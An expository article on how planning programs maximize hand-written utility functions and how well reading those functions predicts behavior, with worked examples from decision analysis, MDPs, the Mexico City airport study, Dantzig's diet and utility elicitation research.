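# Hand-written utility functions in planning agents, and how well they predict what the agent does

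## How a planner uses a hand-written utility function

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Some computer programs choose what to do by maximizing a utility function that people wrote in advance. Researchers have built such programs to recommend medical treatments, steer robots, run telephone dialogues and decide when an office assistant should interrupt its user. One approach, the multiattribute utility model, scores each option on several attributes (measured aspects of an outcome, such as cost, pain or delay) and combines the scores using weights, which set how much a change in one attribute counts relative to a change in another. Another, the influence diagram, adds a graph of uncertain events and decisions. A third, the Markov decision process planner, handles sequences of choices over time.

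In all of these systems, the goal is a table or formula in the program that anyone with access can read, so the systems can be used to test whether someone who has read an agent's goal knows what the agent will do. According to *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), a robot's behavior is a direct consequence of the objective it optimizes, which suggests that reading the objective should be enough to predict the behavior. The paper's starting point is that users struggle to anticipate what a robot will do in complex situations when they have seen only uninformative examples of its behavior.

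The stated utility is the function as written in the system, which may differ from what its designers or users want. The optimizer is the procedure that searches for the option with the highest stated utility.

### Utility and expected utility

An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it needs a way to score actions with several possible outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

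EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella and staying dry has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should leave it. An agent's choice under uncertainty therefore depends on the distances between its utilities as well as their order.

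John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for describing preferences this way. They considered preferences among lotteries, which yield prizes with known probabilities, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Roughly, the axioms require that the person can compare any two lotteries, that the preferences do not run in a circle, that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not reverse the preference between them, and that for any prize ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. The utility function is unique, except that multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each changes no choice.

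The theorem guarantees that some utility function fits a coherent person's choices, but not that the numbers a designer types into a program are that function. Philosophers also object that a utility function can represent a person's preferences without the person really having one. This objection has little force against a program, which has the function in its code, but it does apply to the person whose preferences the code should copy. The axioms also remain contested, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility lists four main challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

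### Influence diagrams

Howard and Matheson introduced influence diagrams in 1981 to model decisions under uncertainty. Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions, and a diamond for the value node, which holds the utility. An arrow into a circle or the diamond marks a dependence, while an arrow into a square marks something the decision maker will know when choosing.

Gregory Cooper worked through a small diagram in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, a paper from the late 1980s, and suggested a medical reading of it. A patient has a disease with probability 0.4. The disease tends to produce an internal condition (probability 0.8 with the disease, 0.1 without), and the condition tends to produce a finding (0.7 with the condition, 0.2 without). The doctor sees only the finding and must choose Action 1 or Action 2. Action 1 has value 4 if the patient has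 the disease and −1 if not. Action 2 has value −3 with the disease and 7 without it.

Suppose the patient has the finding. Averaged over the hidden condition, the probability of the finding is 0.6 in patients with the disease and 0.25 in the rest, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of disease from 0.4 to about 0.62. Action 1 then has an expected value of about 2.1, the figure in Cooper's paper, and Action 2 has an expected value of about 0.85. If the planner doesn't know whether the finding is present, the probability of disease stays at 0.4, and the expected values are 1 for Action 1 and 3 for Action 2. The four utilities are the same in both cases. A reader who looked only at them would see that the largest, 7, belongs to Action 2, and might well expect the planner to choose Action 2 for the patient with the finding, which would be wrong.

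Analysts originally solved influence diagrams by unfolding them into a decision tree, averaging at each chance event and taking the best branch at each decision. Shachter's algorithm, in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, works on the diagram directly. It reverses arrows by Bayes' rule, averages out chance nodes and replaces each decision node with its best alternative, until a single node holds the expected utility of the optimal decision.

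### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by four parts: a set of states S; a set of actions A; a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s; and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function is the MDP's utility function, and it gives a reward at each step that is added up over time.

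Most infinite-horizon versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. Discounting is equivalent to supposing that the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and the best policy follows from the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ].

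In words, a state's value is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted average value of the states that action leads to. Value iteration, a common way to solve the equation, starts by giving every state the value 0, then repeatedly updates the values using the right-hand side. After one pass the values reflect the best single step, after two passes the best two steps, and so on. The procedure stops when a pass changes no state's value by more than a small amount ε.

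In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only uncertain evidence of its state. It keeps a belief state, which gives a probability for every state, and updates it after each action and observation. The policy maps belief states, rather than states, to actions. Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. A robot that starts with equal probability on the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal should assign probability 0.10 to the first square, 0.45 to the second and 0.45 to the fourth. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736.

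A POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. A planner may therefore stop to read a sign because it calculates that looking is valuable, even though someone reading the reward function would find no term that mentions signs.

### A delivery robot

For example, a robot may have to carry a parcel across a laboratory. Its reward function gives 10 for the delivery, subtracts 1 per step and subtracts 5 if the robot breaks equipment. A short route takes 1 step and has a 10% risk of breakage. A safe route takes 4 steps and has no risk. The parcel arrives either way, and rewards are not discounted.

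The short route scores 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and the safe route scores 10 − 4 = 6. Value iteration computes the same scores by working backward from the goal. On the safe route, the last square before the goal is worth 9, the one before it 8, then 7, then 6 at the start. There the planner compares 6 with 8.5 and takes the short route.

The planner switches from the short route only when the breakage penalty exceeds 30, because that route scores 9 minus a tenth of the penalty. Someone who read only the breakage term might expect a careful robot, since the current penalty is five times the penalty for a step.

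| Change to the example | Short route | Safe route | Planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 6 | short |
| Breakage penalty 31 | 5.9 | 6 | safe |
| Risk of breakage 70% | 5.5 | 6 | safe |
| Step cost 0.1 | 9.4 | 9.6 | safe |
| Delivery reward 100 | 98.5 | 96 | short |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 8.5 | 3.85 | short |

The delivery reward is the largest number in the function, but it doesn't affect the choice of route because the agent earns it on either one. The discount factor is not a term of the reward, yet it raises the penalty needed to make the agent choose the cautious route from 30 to about 51. Predicting the agent's choice therefore requires all the terms of the utility function and the probabilities.

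A reader predicting the planner's choice also needs to know which actions are available, because adding one can change the choice even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose the 10% risk means that equipment blocks the short route one time in ten, and the robot can now check the route first for a 1-point deduction. Checking and then choosing a route has an expected score of 7.7. The planner still takes the short route unchecked at a penalty of 5, but it checks first once the penalty passes 13, and it never takes the safe route without checking.

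### Where a gap can come from

When a planner does something that a reader of its utility function did not expect, there are five possible causes, either in the function or outside it.

An omitted attribute is something people care about that has no term in the utility function, so the amount of it does not affect how the planner scores a plan. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happens. A designer checks a reward against the scenarios that come to mind, and the agent later meets a new one, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, where the same reward leads to unwanted behavior.

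HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanlike robots, provides a recent example of unforeseen optima, which are options that score highly on the stated utility but that its designers did not expect or want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The study was small, and the raters were two of the paper's authors. The team then scripted two policies by hand, one that hops facing backward and one that rocks in place, and both earned comparable reward. The problem was therefore in the reward itself rather than the learning procedure.

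A weight is wrong if it misstates how much an attribute should count. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for staying parked to rank higher. Weights are also hard to infer from the task alone. People who tuned rewards for the same simulated lunar lander in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) ended with widely different weights, especially on distance, tilt, crashing and safe landing.

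An elicitation error occurs when a person is asked for utilities or weights and gives an answer that does not match their preferences. For example, a laboratory technician who sets the breakage penalty while thinking of a beaker will set it too low for a corridor full of microscopes. The remedy is to ask a better question, whereas a weight that a programmer guessed calls for asking someone in the first place.

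The remaining two sources do not change the utility function. Kaelbling and colleagues state the planning problem as finding the best behavior "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", but real models are neither complete nor correct. If the true risk on the short route is 70% and the planner's model uses 10%, the planner calculates a value of 8.5 for that route and the robot takes it, although its true value is 5.5. Someone who reads only the rewards cannot see this error.

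The last source is an approximate optimizer. Cooper notes that solving influence diagrams is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. POMDPs are harder still. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), solving them exactly is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon and undecidable over an infinite one, so practical planners approximate. Approximation does not always change the choice. For value iteration, Kaelbling and colleagues cite an upper bound of 2εγ/(1 − γ) on the loss. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 this is 0.18, far too little to overturn a margin like the delivery robot's. Cooper describes algorithms that tighten upper and lower bounds on each option until one option's lower bound exceeds every rival's upper bound. That option is then known to be the best, even though its exact value is not. Other approximations have no such guarantee. In *Explaining Reinforcement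 Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a game-playing agent had an error in its learned value estimates. Only 8 participants pointed it out, all of whom had seen the agent's rewards.

### What counts as a correct prediction

A utility function predicts a planner's behavior if someone who reads the function, without running the optimizer, foresees the action the planner chooses. Explaining the action afterward does not count as prediction, because some term of the delivery robot's reward can account for any route it takes.

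The condition about the optimizer excludes designers who have already watched what their function leads to. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes accounts from researchers behind 8 publications of how they arrived at their reward functions. In all 8 cases, they had adjusted weights or attributes by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them. Their confidence about what the function leads to is therefore no evidence that a new reader could tell. The condition also excludes a reader who does the full sum by hand, as with the two routes above, since that amounts to running the optimizer. In problems with thousands of states, the full sum is impractical to do by hand, so a reader has to judge.

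There is little evidence on how well people can predict an agent's behavior when they read its utility function for the first time. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to pick reward functions that would produce good policies. Giving them a measure of how well each function agreed with a human's rankings of behavior raised their success rate by 41% compared with reading the functions alone. The practitioners were choosing among functions rather than predicting a particular action, but the result suggests that specialists miss things when they have only the code.

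It is also possible to predict the outcome of an agent's plan without being able to predict the individual steps. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, in which a friend drives a passenger to the airport through an unfamiliar neighborhood. The passenger can predict that the car will reach the airport but not which turns the friend will take. Anyone who reads the delivery robot's reward can likewise predict that the parcel will arrive, but not the route, which the owner of the equipment needs to know.

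## Choosing what the utility function measures

The delivery robot's reward function covers delivery, steps and breakage because someone decided that those things mattered. Decision analysts, who help people make hard choices by writing down the options, probabilities and preferences, treat deciding what matters as a separate stage of the work. In the 1960s and 1970s they developed methods for choosing which attributes to measure and formulas for combining them. These were mostly meant for choices that a person would make after reading the analysis.

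### Building a list of attributes

Analysts often split a broad objective into narrower ones until they can measure each, forming a tree called an objectives hierarchy. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, sketch a deliberately simplified one for choosing missile-defense sites. The broad objective is to protect the nation against nuclear attack, which they split into deterring an attack and limiting the damage if deterrence fails. They measure deterrence by the percentage of retaliatory forces that would survive a first strike, and damage by the percentages of the population, industry and agriculture that would survive. Only these four percentages enter the utility function, but the upper levels of the tree help analysts notice missing measures.

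The analysts must first decide whose preferences the function should represent. In the missile example, the function should ideally reflect the interests of the whole country, but a few officials would make the decision, and they would not fully agree with one another.

A list of objectives is complete if it covers everything that would lead the decision maker to prefer one option to another. People find this hard even for their own decisions. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a choice they had already made. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28. Those who completed the exercise correctly, 62 students, ticked 13.6 on average, of which 7.6 had not appeared on their own lists. Seeing an objective in print may encourage people to tick it,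 but when the students ranked the objectives, 71% had left at least one of their top five off their own lists. Prompts help somewhat. In Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, people listed more objectives, of similar quality, when they were shown category names or warned that some objectives were missing.

The list should also avoid counting the same thing twice. Bond and colleagues distinguish fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which help achieve other objectives. Some students want to learn more only because it will raise their salary. If a model of their decisions scores both learning and salary, it counts salary twice.

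Suppose the delivery robot's designer also subtracts 1 per step for battery use, although battery use matters only because recharging takes time, which the step cost already covers. This in effect doubles the weight on time. The short route then scores 7.5 and the safe route 2, and the breakage penalty needed to make the planner choose the safe route rises from 30 to 60.

### Natural, constructed and proxy scales

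Each attribute needs a scale. A natural scale is one already in general use for the objective, such as dollars for cost or minutes for travel time. Prestige has no natural scale, so an analyst may write a constructed scale, for example five levels with a description of each. A proxy scale measures the decision's ultimate objective indirectly, through something related to it (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987, *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*).

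*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* recommends attributes that are unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Proxy attributes are less direct, and people usually use them because the direct measure is hard to obtain. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a study by a doctoral student, Gros, of where to put nuclear power stations on the New England coast. The study's four proxy attributes were monetary cost, the population within fifteen miles, the temperature of the released cooling water and the capacity of the site.

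The population figure presumably represents the harm an accident could do. A person comparing a few ordinary sites could rely on it, but a program searching the whole coast for the lowest figure might pick a site with a large town sixteen miles away. Someone who had read "population" in the list of attributes would not expect that.

### Adding and multiplying attributes

The simplest way to combine attributes is to add them up. Let u_i be the utility of attribute i on its own, scaled from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best, and let k_i be its weight. The additive form is

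u = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + … + k_nu_n, where the weights sum to 1.

The multiplicative form is

1 + ku = (1 + kk_1u_1)(1 + kk_2u_2) … (1 + kk_nu_n).

Here the weights do not sum to 1, and the extra constant k is the nonzero number above −1 that satisfies 1 + k = (1 + kk_1) … (1 + kk_n). In both forms, k_i is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best and the others at their worst.

The additive and multiplicative forms both require independence conditions. Keeney gives two conditions for utility functions with three or more attributes. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent if the trade-off between them does not depend on the levels of the other attributes. An attribute is utility independent if preferences among gambles on it alone do not depend on the levels of the other attributes. If one attribute is utility independent, and each pair containing it is preferentially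 independent, the utility function must be additive or multiplicative.

The additive form also requires that the person's preferences depend only on the probabilities for each attribute separately, not on which levels occur together. To test this for two attributes, an analyst can offer a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives either both attributes at their best or both at their worst. The second gives one attribute at its best and the other at its worst, with the coin deciding which. If the person prefers either toss to the other, the additive form does not fit.

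Choosing an additive or a multiplicative form can change the decision. Keeney reports that Krischer's study of treatments for cleft lip and palate used four attributes: cost, speech, hearing and appearance. In an invented example that uses only speech and hearing, treatment A scores 0.95 on speech and 0.1 on hearing, while treatment B scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights of 0.5, the additive form gives A 0.525 and B 0.5. With weights of 0.4 each, k is 1.25, and the multiplicative form gives A 0.439 and B 0.45. The additive form lets a near-perfect score on one attribute make up for a very poor score on the other, which is one way an optimizer arrives at an extreme optimum. Both forms weight speech and hearing equally, so a reader who looked only at the relative weights would miss the difference.

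The missile example shows how independence can fail. Fischer and colleagues suppose that only 10% of the nation's agriculture survives, and ask whether 80% of the population surviving would then be preferable to 40%. More survivors would ordinarily be better, but with so little food, a higher survival rate might lead to fewer people alive five years later. Whether a higher survival rate is better would then depend on the level of agriculture, so population would not be utility independent. Neither form can represent this preference, because in both, raising one attribute's utility never lowers the total.

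Their remedy is to test independence only over the outcomes under consideration. Independence may hold well enough if every scenario leaves at least 30% of agriculture. This is sensible for an analyst with a fixed set of sites. But a planner that generates its own options may find one outside the tested range, and the formula will still assign it a utility even though independence may not hold there.

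More flexible formulas require more questions. In a 1965 study that Keeney summarizes, Yntema and Klem used one to model how safe 20 Air Force pilots considered various landing conditions. It had only three attributes (cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel) but needed eight scaling constants. The number doubles with each added attribute, so six attributes would need 64. The researchers compared each pilot's function with that pilot's choices within 40 pairs of situations and judged the results satisfactory. Keeney considers only the additive and multiplicative forms practical for more than about four attributes, and he recommends them as approximations even when their conditions don't hold exactly.

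### The Mexico City airport

In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. Keeney, Richard de Neufville and Howard Raiffa worked with the ministry on a decision analysis. Each strategy assigned domestic, international and military flights to different sites. *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) describes how the model scored strategies on six attributes: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access time. The team assessed the Director of Airports' utility function over these attributes.

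A second model for comparing ways the government could proceed added less tangible factors, such as political effects, prestige and the flexibility to adapt the policy later.

The ministry wanted to close the existing airport, which the city had surrounded, and build a new one at Zumpango, forty kilometers to the north. According to the policy scholar Sandford Borins, who knew Raiffa at Harvard, the analysis recommended upgrading the existing airport before making a huge, irreversible commitment to Zumpango.

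A reader of the six attributes would have had trouble predicting that advice. Moving flights away from a crowded city reduces noise and improves safety but increases access time, so the net result depends on the weights and on traffic forecasts. None of the six measures how well a plan keeps options open, which is the main advantage of upgrading first. The second model's list includes flexibility, so its reader would have had a better chance of predicting the advice.

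The government did not simply follow the advice. It expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented construction, and President Vicente Fox's government revoked the expropriation in 2001. That August, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Fox was about to choose between two sites and that the existing airport was expected to fill up in 2006. The existing airport eventually grew to a capacity of nearly 40 million passengers. Enrique Peña Nieto's government later decided to replace it with a new airport at Texcoco, closer to the city than Zumpango, but the next government canceled that project during construction.

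These events fit the advice, but they do not show that the utility function was right. Borins attributes the growth in capacity to better avionics, peak pricing and other changes, which are matters for the forecasts rather than the preferences. Keeney wrote that the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations but that its effect on the final decision was unclear. The Director of Airports' preferences also left out residents who opposed the new airport and had the power to stop it. Gros, by contrast, assessed separate utility functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups.

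### Dantzig's diet

In the airport study, officials decided whether to act on the recommendation. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method for solving linear programs, tried following an optimizer's answers himself. In a linear program, the objective and all the limits are weighted sums, so the objective is an additive utility function in which every extra unit of an attribute is worth as much as the one before.

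*Optimized Diet*, a textbook passage, describes a restaurant that must add vegetables to each dish to supply 0.5 mg of vitamin A, 15 mg of vitamin C and 4 g of fiber at the lowest cost. It can use carrots, cabbage and a leftover stock of pickled cucumbers. The cheapest mix is 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber. A careful reader could see roughly why, since a euro buys about 67 g of fiber as cucumber, against 40 g as carrot or cabbage. The program therefore gets most of the fiber from cucumber and uses the other two to supply the missing vitamins.

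Lopsided answers of this kind are normal. If a linear program of this type has a best solution, at least one best solution uses no more foods than there are requirements. An early test of the simplex method had nine requirements and 77 foods, so the cheapest diet needed at most nine foods. It cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than a diet the economist George Stigler had found without the method.

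*The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes how Dantzig used a linear program to plan his own diet in the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight. The program had over 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Because dieters are always hungry, he wanted to maximize the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He asked his wife, Anne, to cook whatever the computer chose.

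The first menu was odd but possible, except that it also included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so every pound counted as a pound of fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and left it out. Nobody could have foreseen this from the objective alone. Someone who also had the food table, and sorted it by dry weight per calorie, would probably have found vinegar near the top. The error was in the data, and an accurate figure for water would have fixed it. (*Optimized Diet* retells the amount as "several liters"; 500 gallons is about 1,900. Dantzig's own figures are recollections from nearly forty years later.)

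The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig mixed four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit out the brine. He then added an upper bound of three cubes a day, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. This time an attribute, salt, was missing. Bouillon cubes are largely salt, which is dry and has no calories, so they suit the objective almost perfectly, and a reader who thought about salt could have predicted trouble. When Dantzig asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much, but the program included nothing equivalent.

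The third menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls of finely milled bran, so he put an upper bound on bran in the model. By then a reader could have guessed that the menu would include a dry food with few calories for its weight. Predicting bran specifically would have required working out which such food also met the remaining requirements, which is most of what the optimizer does.

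The fourth menu was almost the same as the third, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Dantzig thought molasses and bran had similar nutritional content. This menu was the easiest to predict, since capping one food leads the program to its nearest substitute. Dantzig added no more constraints because Anne had tired of the game.

Each patch worked as intended, and in four runs the menus went from impossible to unpleasant. But each cap limited only one food. A limit on total salt would have covered bouillon and every other salty food. A fullness score that leveled off as the amount of any one food increased would have discouraged both the bran and the molasses. Dantzig could also have set a sensible maximum for each of the 500 foods in advance, but that would have meant planning much of the diet by hand.

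None of these changes fixes the objective. Dry weight is a proxy for fullness, but it gives almost no credit to soup or fresh vegetables, which are filling but mostly water. It also leaves out taste and digestion. Researchers have since proved a theorem about when optimizing an incomplete list of attributes does harm, and built planners that ask a person about possible side effects before acting.

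Dantzig's wife, Anne, checked each menu before he ate any of it. She thought the menus contained some good ideas, so she wrote her own diet, and he lost 22 pounds on it.

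## Eliciting utilities and weights from people

An analyst who builds a utility function for someone else has to elicit the numbers by asking that person questions. Farquhar (1982) compared about two dozen ways to do this in *Utility Assessment Methods*. A session usually has five steps. The analyst sets up a scale and explains the procedure, works out general properties of the person's preferences (such as whether more is always better), asks the person to compare gambles, fits a curve to the answers, and checks them for consistency. If there are several attributes, the analyst usually repeats this for each one and then elicits the weights.

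### Gambles and years of life

In the standard gamble, also called probability equivalence, the analyst looks for a gamble exactly as good as some sure outcome. One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantees that such a gamble exists.

The delivery robot's designer could use this method to set the breakage penalty. She asks the laboratory technician to consider three deliveries: a one-step delivery with nothing broken (the best), a one-step delivery with broken equipment (the worst), and a four-step delivery with nothing broken. She gives the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Then she offers him a choice between the slow delivery for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. At p = 0.99 he takes the gamble, and at p = 0.80 he takes the slow delivery. She narrows the gap until he cannot choose, which happens at 0.95.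 The two options are then equally good, so

U(slow delivery) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

In the robot's units, the best outcome scores 9, the slow delivery 6, and the worst 9 − B, where B is the breakage penalty. The technician's answer of 0.95 means that 6 = 9 − 0.05B, so B is 60, twice the penalty at which the planner switches to the safe route. If he had stopped at 0.85, B would be 20 and the robot would take the short route.

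When answers are close to 1, a small change in the answer greatly changes the implied penalty, which doubles from 150 to 300 as the answer goes from 0.98 to 0.99. The designers of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph-node disease, had this problem when they asked people about very small risks of death.

With the certainty equivalence method, the analyst fixes the gamble and asks which sure outcome is equally good. The technician considers a gamble with a 90% chance of the best delivery and a 10% chance of the worst, and says how many steps would make a safe delivery as good as the gamble. If his penalty is 60, the gamble is worth 9 − 6 = 3, so he should answer 7 steps. If he answers 3 steps, the implied penalty is 20.

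Medical researchers also use the time trade-off, which involves no gamble. The analyst asks how many years in full health would be as good as 24 years with some condition. A person who says 18 gives the condition a utility of 18/24 = 0.75, if every year of life is worth the same. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (2005), Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues fitted a power curve to students' answers about longer and shorter lives. Under expected utility, the median exponents ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, so each added year was worth less than the one before. With an exponent of 0.46, the answer of 18 years implies a utility of 0.88.

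### Swings and pairwise comparisons

An analyst can also elicit weights with gambles, since each weight is the utility of a particular outcome, but swing weighting is quicker. A patient might, for example, be choosing among treatments that cost €0 to €2,000, cause 0 to 10 days of severe pain, and require a wait of 0 to 8 weeks.

1. The analyst describes a treatment that is worst on everything: €2,000, 10 days of pain and an 8-week wait.
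2. The patient says which attribute she would most like to move from its worst level to its best. She picks pain, and that swing gets 100 points.
3. She rates the other swings against it, giving 60 points to cost and 40 to delay.
4. The analyst divides each by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5 for pain, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for delay.

Treatment A costs €500, causes 6 days of pain and has a 2-week wait. Treatment B costs €1,500, causes 2 days of pain and has the same wait. If each attribute's utility runs in a straight line from worst to best, the scores are

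A: 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.625,

and the analyst recommends B.

In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the person compares every pair of attributes and says how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose the patient rates pain as 2 times as important as cost, cost as 2 times as important as delay, and pain as 3 times as important as delay. The rows of the comparison table are then 1, 2, 3 for pain; ½, 1, 2 for cost; and ⅓, ½, 1 for delay. With three attributes, the analyst can multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root of each product, and divide each root by the sum of the roots. This gives weights of 0.54 for pain, 0.30 for cost and 0.16 for delay.

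Her answers are slightly inconsistent, since 2 times 2 is 4 and she said 3. Analysts measure such inconsistency with a consistency ratio, and they usually ask the person to reconsider if it exceeds 0.1. Here it is below 0.01. The ratio only compares her answers with one another, so it cannot detect whether she misunderstood the question. She may well have, because the analyst asked whether pain matters more than cost without saying how much pain or how much money.

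### Gamble questions that should agree

Every question that compares a sure outcome with a gamble involves four quantities: the sure outcome, the gamble's better and worse results, and the probability of the better result. The analyst fixes three and asks for the fourth. Under expected utility, the resulting utilities are the same whichever quantity the person supplies.

Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, suspected that it does. They reanalyzed 30 utility curves for money that two other researchers had pooled from five studies. In the studies that used certainty equivalence, 16 of 17 curves were convex below the target level, which describes people who gamble to avoid a loss. In the studies that used probability equivalence, 9 of 11 were concave there, which describes people who avoid gambling. The studies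 had different participants, so this comparison alone could not show that the method caused the difference. The published version, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), reported experiments on this difference and four others. For example, people expressed different preferences about a risk depending on whether they were taking it on or transferring it to someone else. Hershey and Schoemaker then put both kinds of question to the same people in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), and probability equivalence again produced systematically higher utilities.

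Farquhar gives a simple example of what may be going wrong. Many people prefer $45 for certain to a 50% chance of $100, but also prefer a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $45. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by ten, so no utility function fits both choices. Psychologists call this the certainty effect, because an outcome seems to gain extra value when it is certain. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, most respondents were mildly embarrassed, but very few wanted to change their answers.

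Bleichrodt and colleagues measured how much the results of different methods can differ. Over five sessions at least a week apart, 65 economics students in Murcia, Spain, answered five kinds of question about the same health states. State A involved some problems with walking and washing, moderate pain, and moderate anxiety or depression. In each gamble, the bad result was death. The table gives the median answers for 24 years in state A and the utility each implies if every year counts the same.

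| Method | What the student compared | Median answer | Implied utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence | 24 years in state A for certain, or 24 healthy years with probability p | p = 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Certainty equivalence | x years in state A for certain, or 24 healthy years with probability p | x = 27 | 0.60 |
| Value equivalence | 24 years in state A for certain, or x healthy years with probability p | x = 28 | 0.79 |
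| Probability lottery equivalence | 35% chance of 24 years in state A, or 24 healthy years with probability r | r = 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Value lottery equivalence | 35% chance of 24 years in state A, or 35% chance of x healthy years | x = 11 | 0.46 |

For the second and third questions, the researchers reused each student's p from the first. A student whose answers fit expected utility would have said 24 years both times. The two questions with a gamble on each side gave similar utilities, well below those from questions with a sure option. The published version of the paper (2007) cites an experiment in which the utility of a single health state also varied with the procedure, from 0.48 to 0.80.

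A difference of this size can change a recommendation. An operation that gives a patient in state A a 65% chance of 24 healthy years and a 35% chance of death has an expected utility of 0.65. A planner that used either of the two highest utilities in the table would advise against the operation, and one that used any of the other three would recommend it. Someone who saw only the number in the program, and not the question used to elicit it, could not tell which kind of planner it was.

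### Wording, splitting and ranges

For decades, doctors have used elicited preferences to choose treatments. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer, for whom surgery may offer better long-term survival than radiation but carries an immediate risk of death. The patients were quite averse to that risk, and for several of them the analysis favored radiation. For *Speech and survival* (1981), the same researchers asked 12 healthy firefighters and 25 healthy managers how they would value a longer life against keeping their voices if they had cancer of the larynx. About 20% would choose radiation, which preserves speech but leads to lower survival than surgery.

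The way an analyst describes the options can alter such choices. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some respondents read the probabilities of living and others the probabilities of dying. Saying that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation gives the same information as saying that 10 die, yet surgery was substantially more attractive to the people who read about survival. The physicians showed this effect too, despite their medical training. Surgery was also more attractive when the researchers identified the treatments by name and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at various times.

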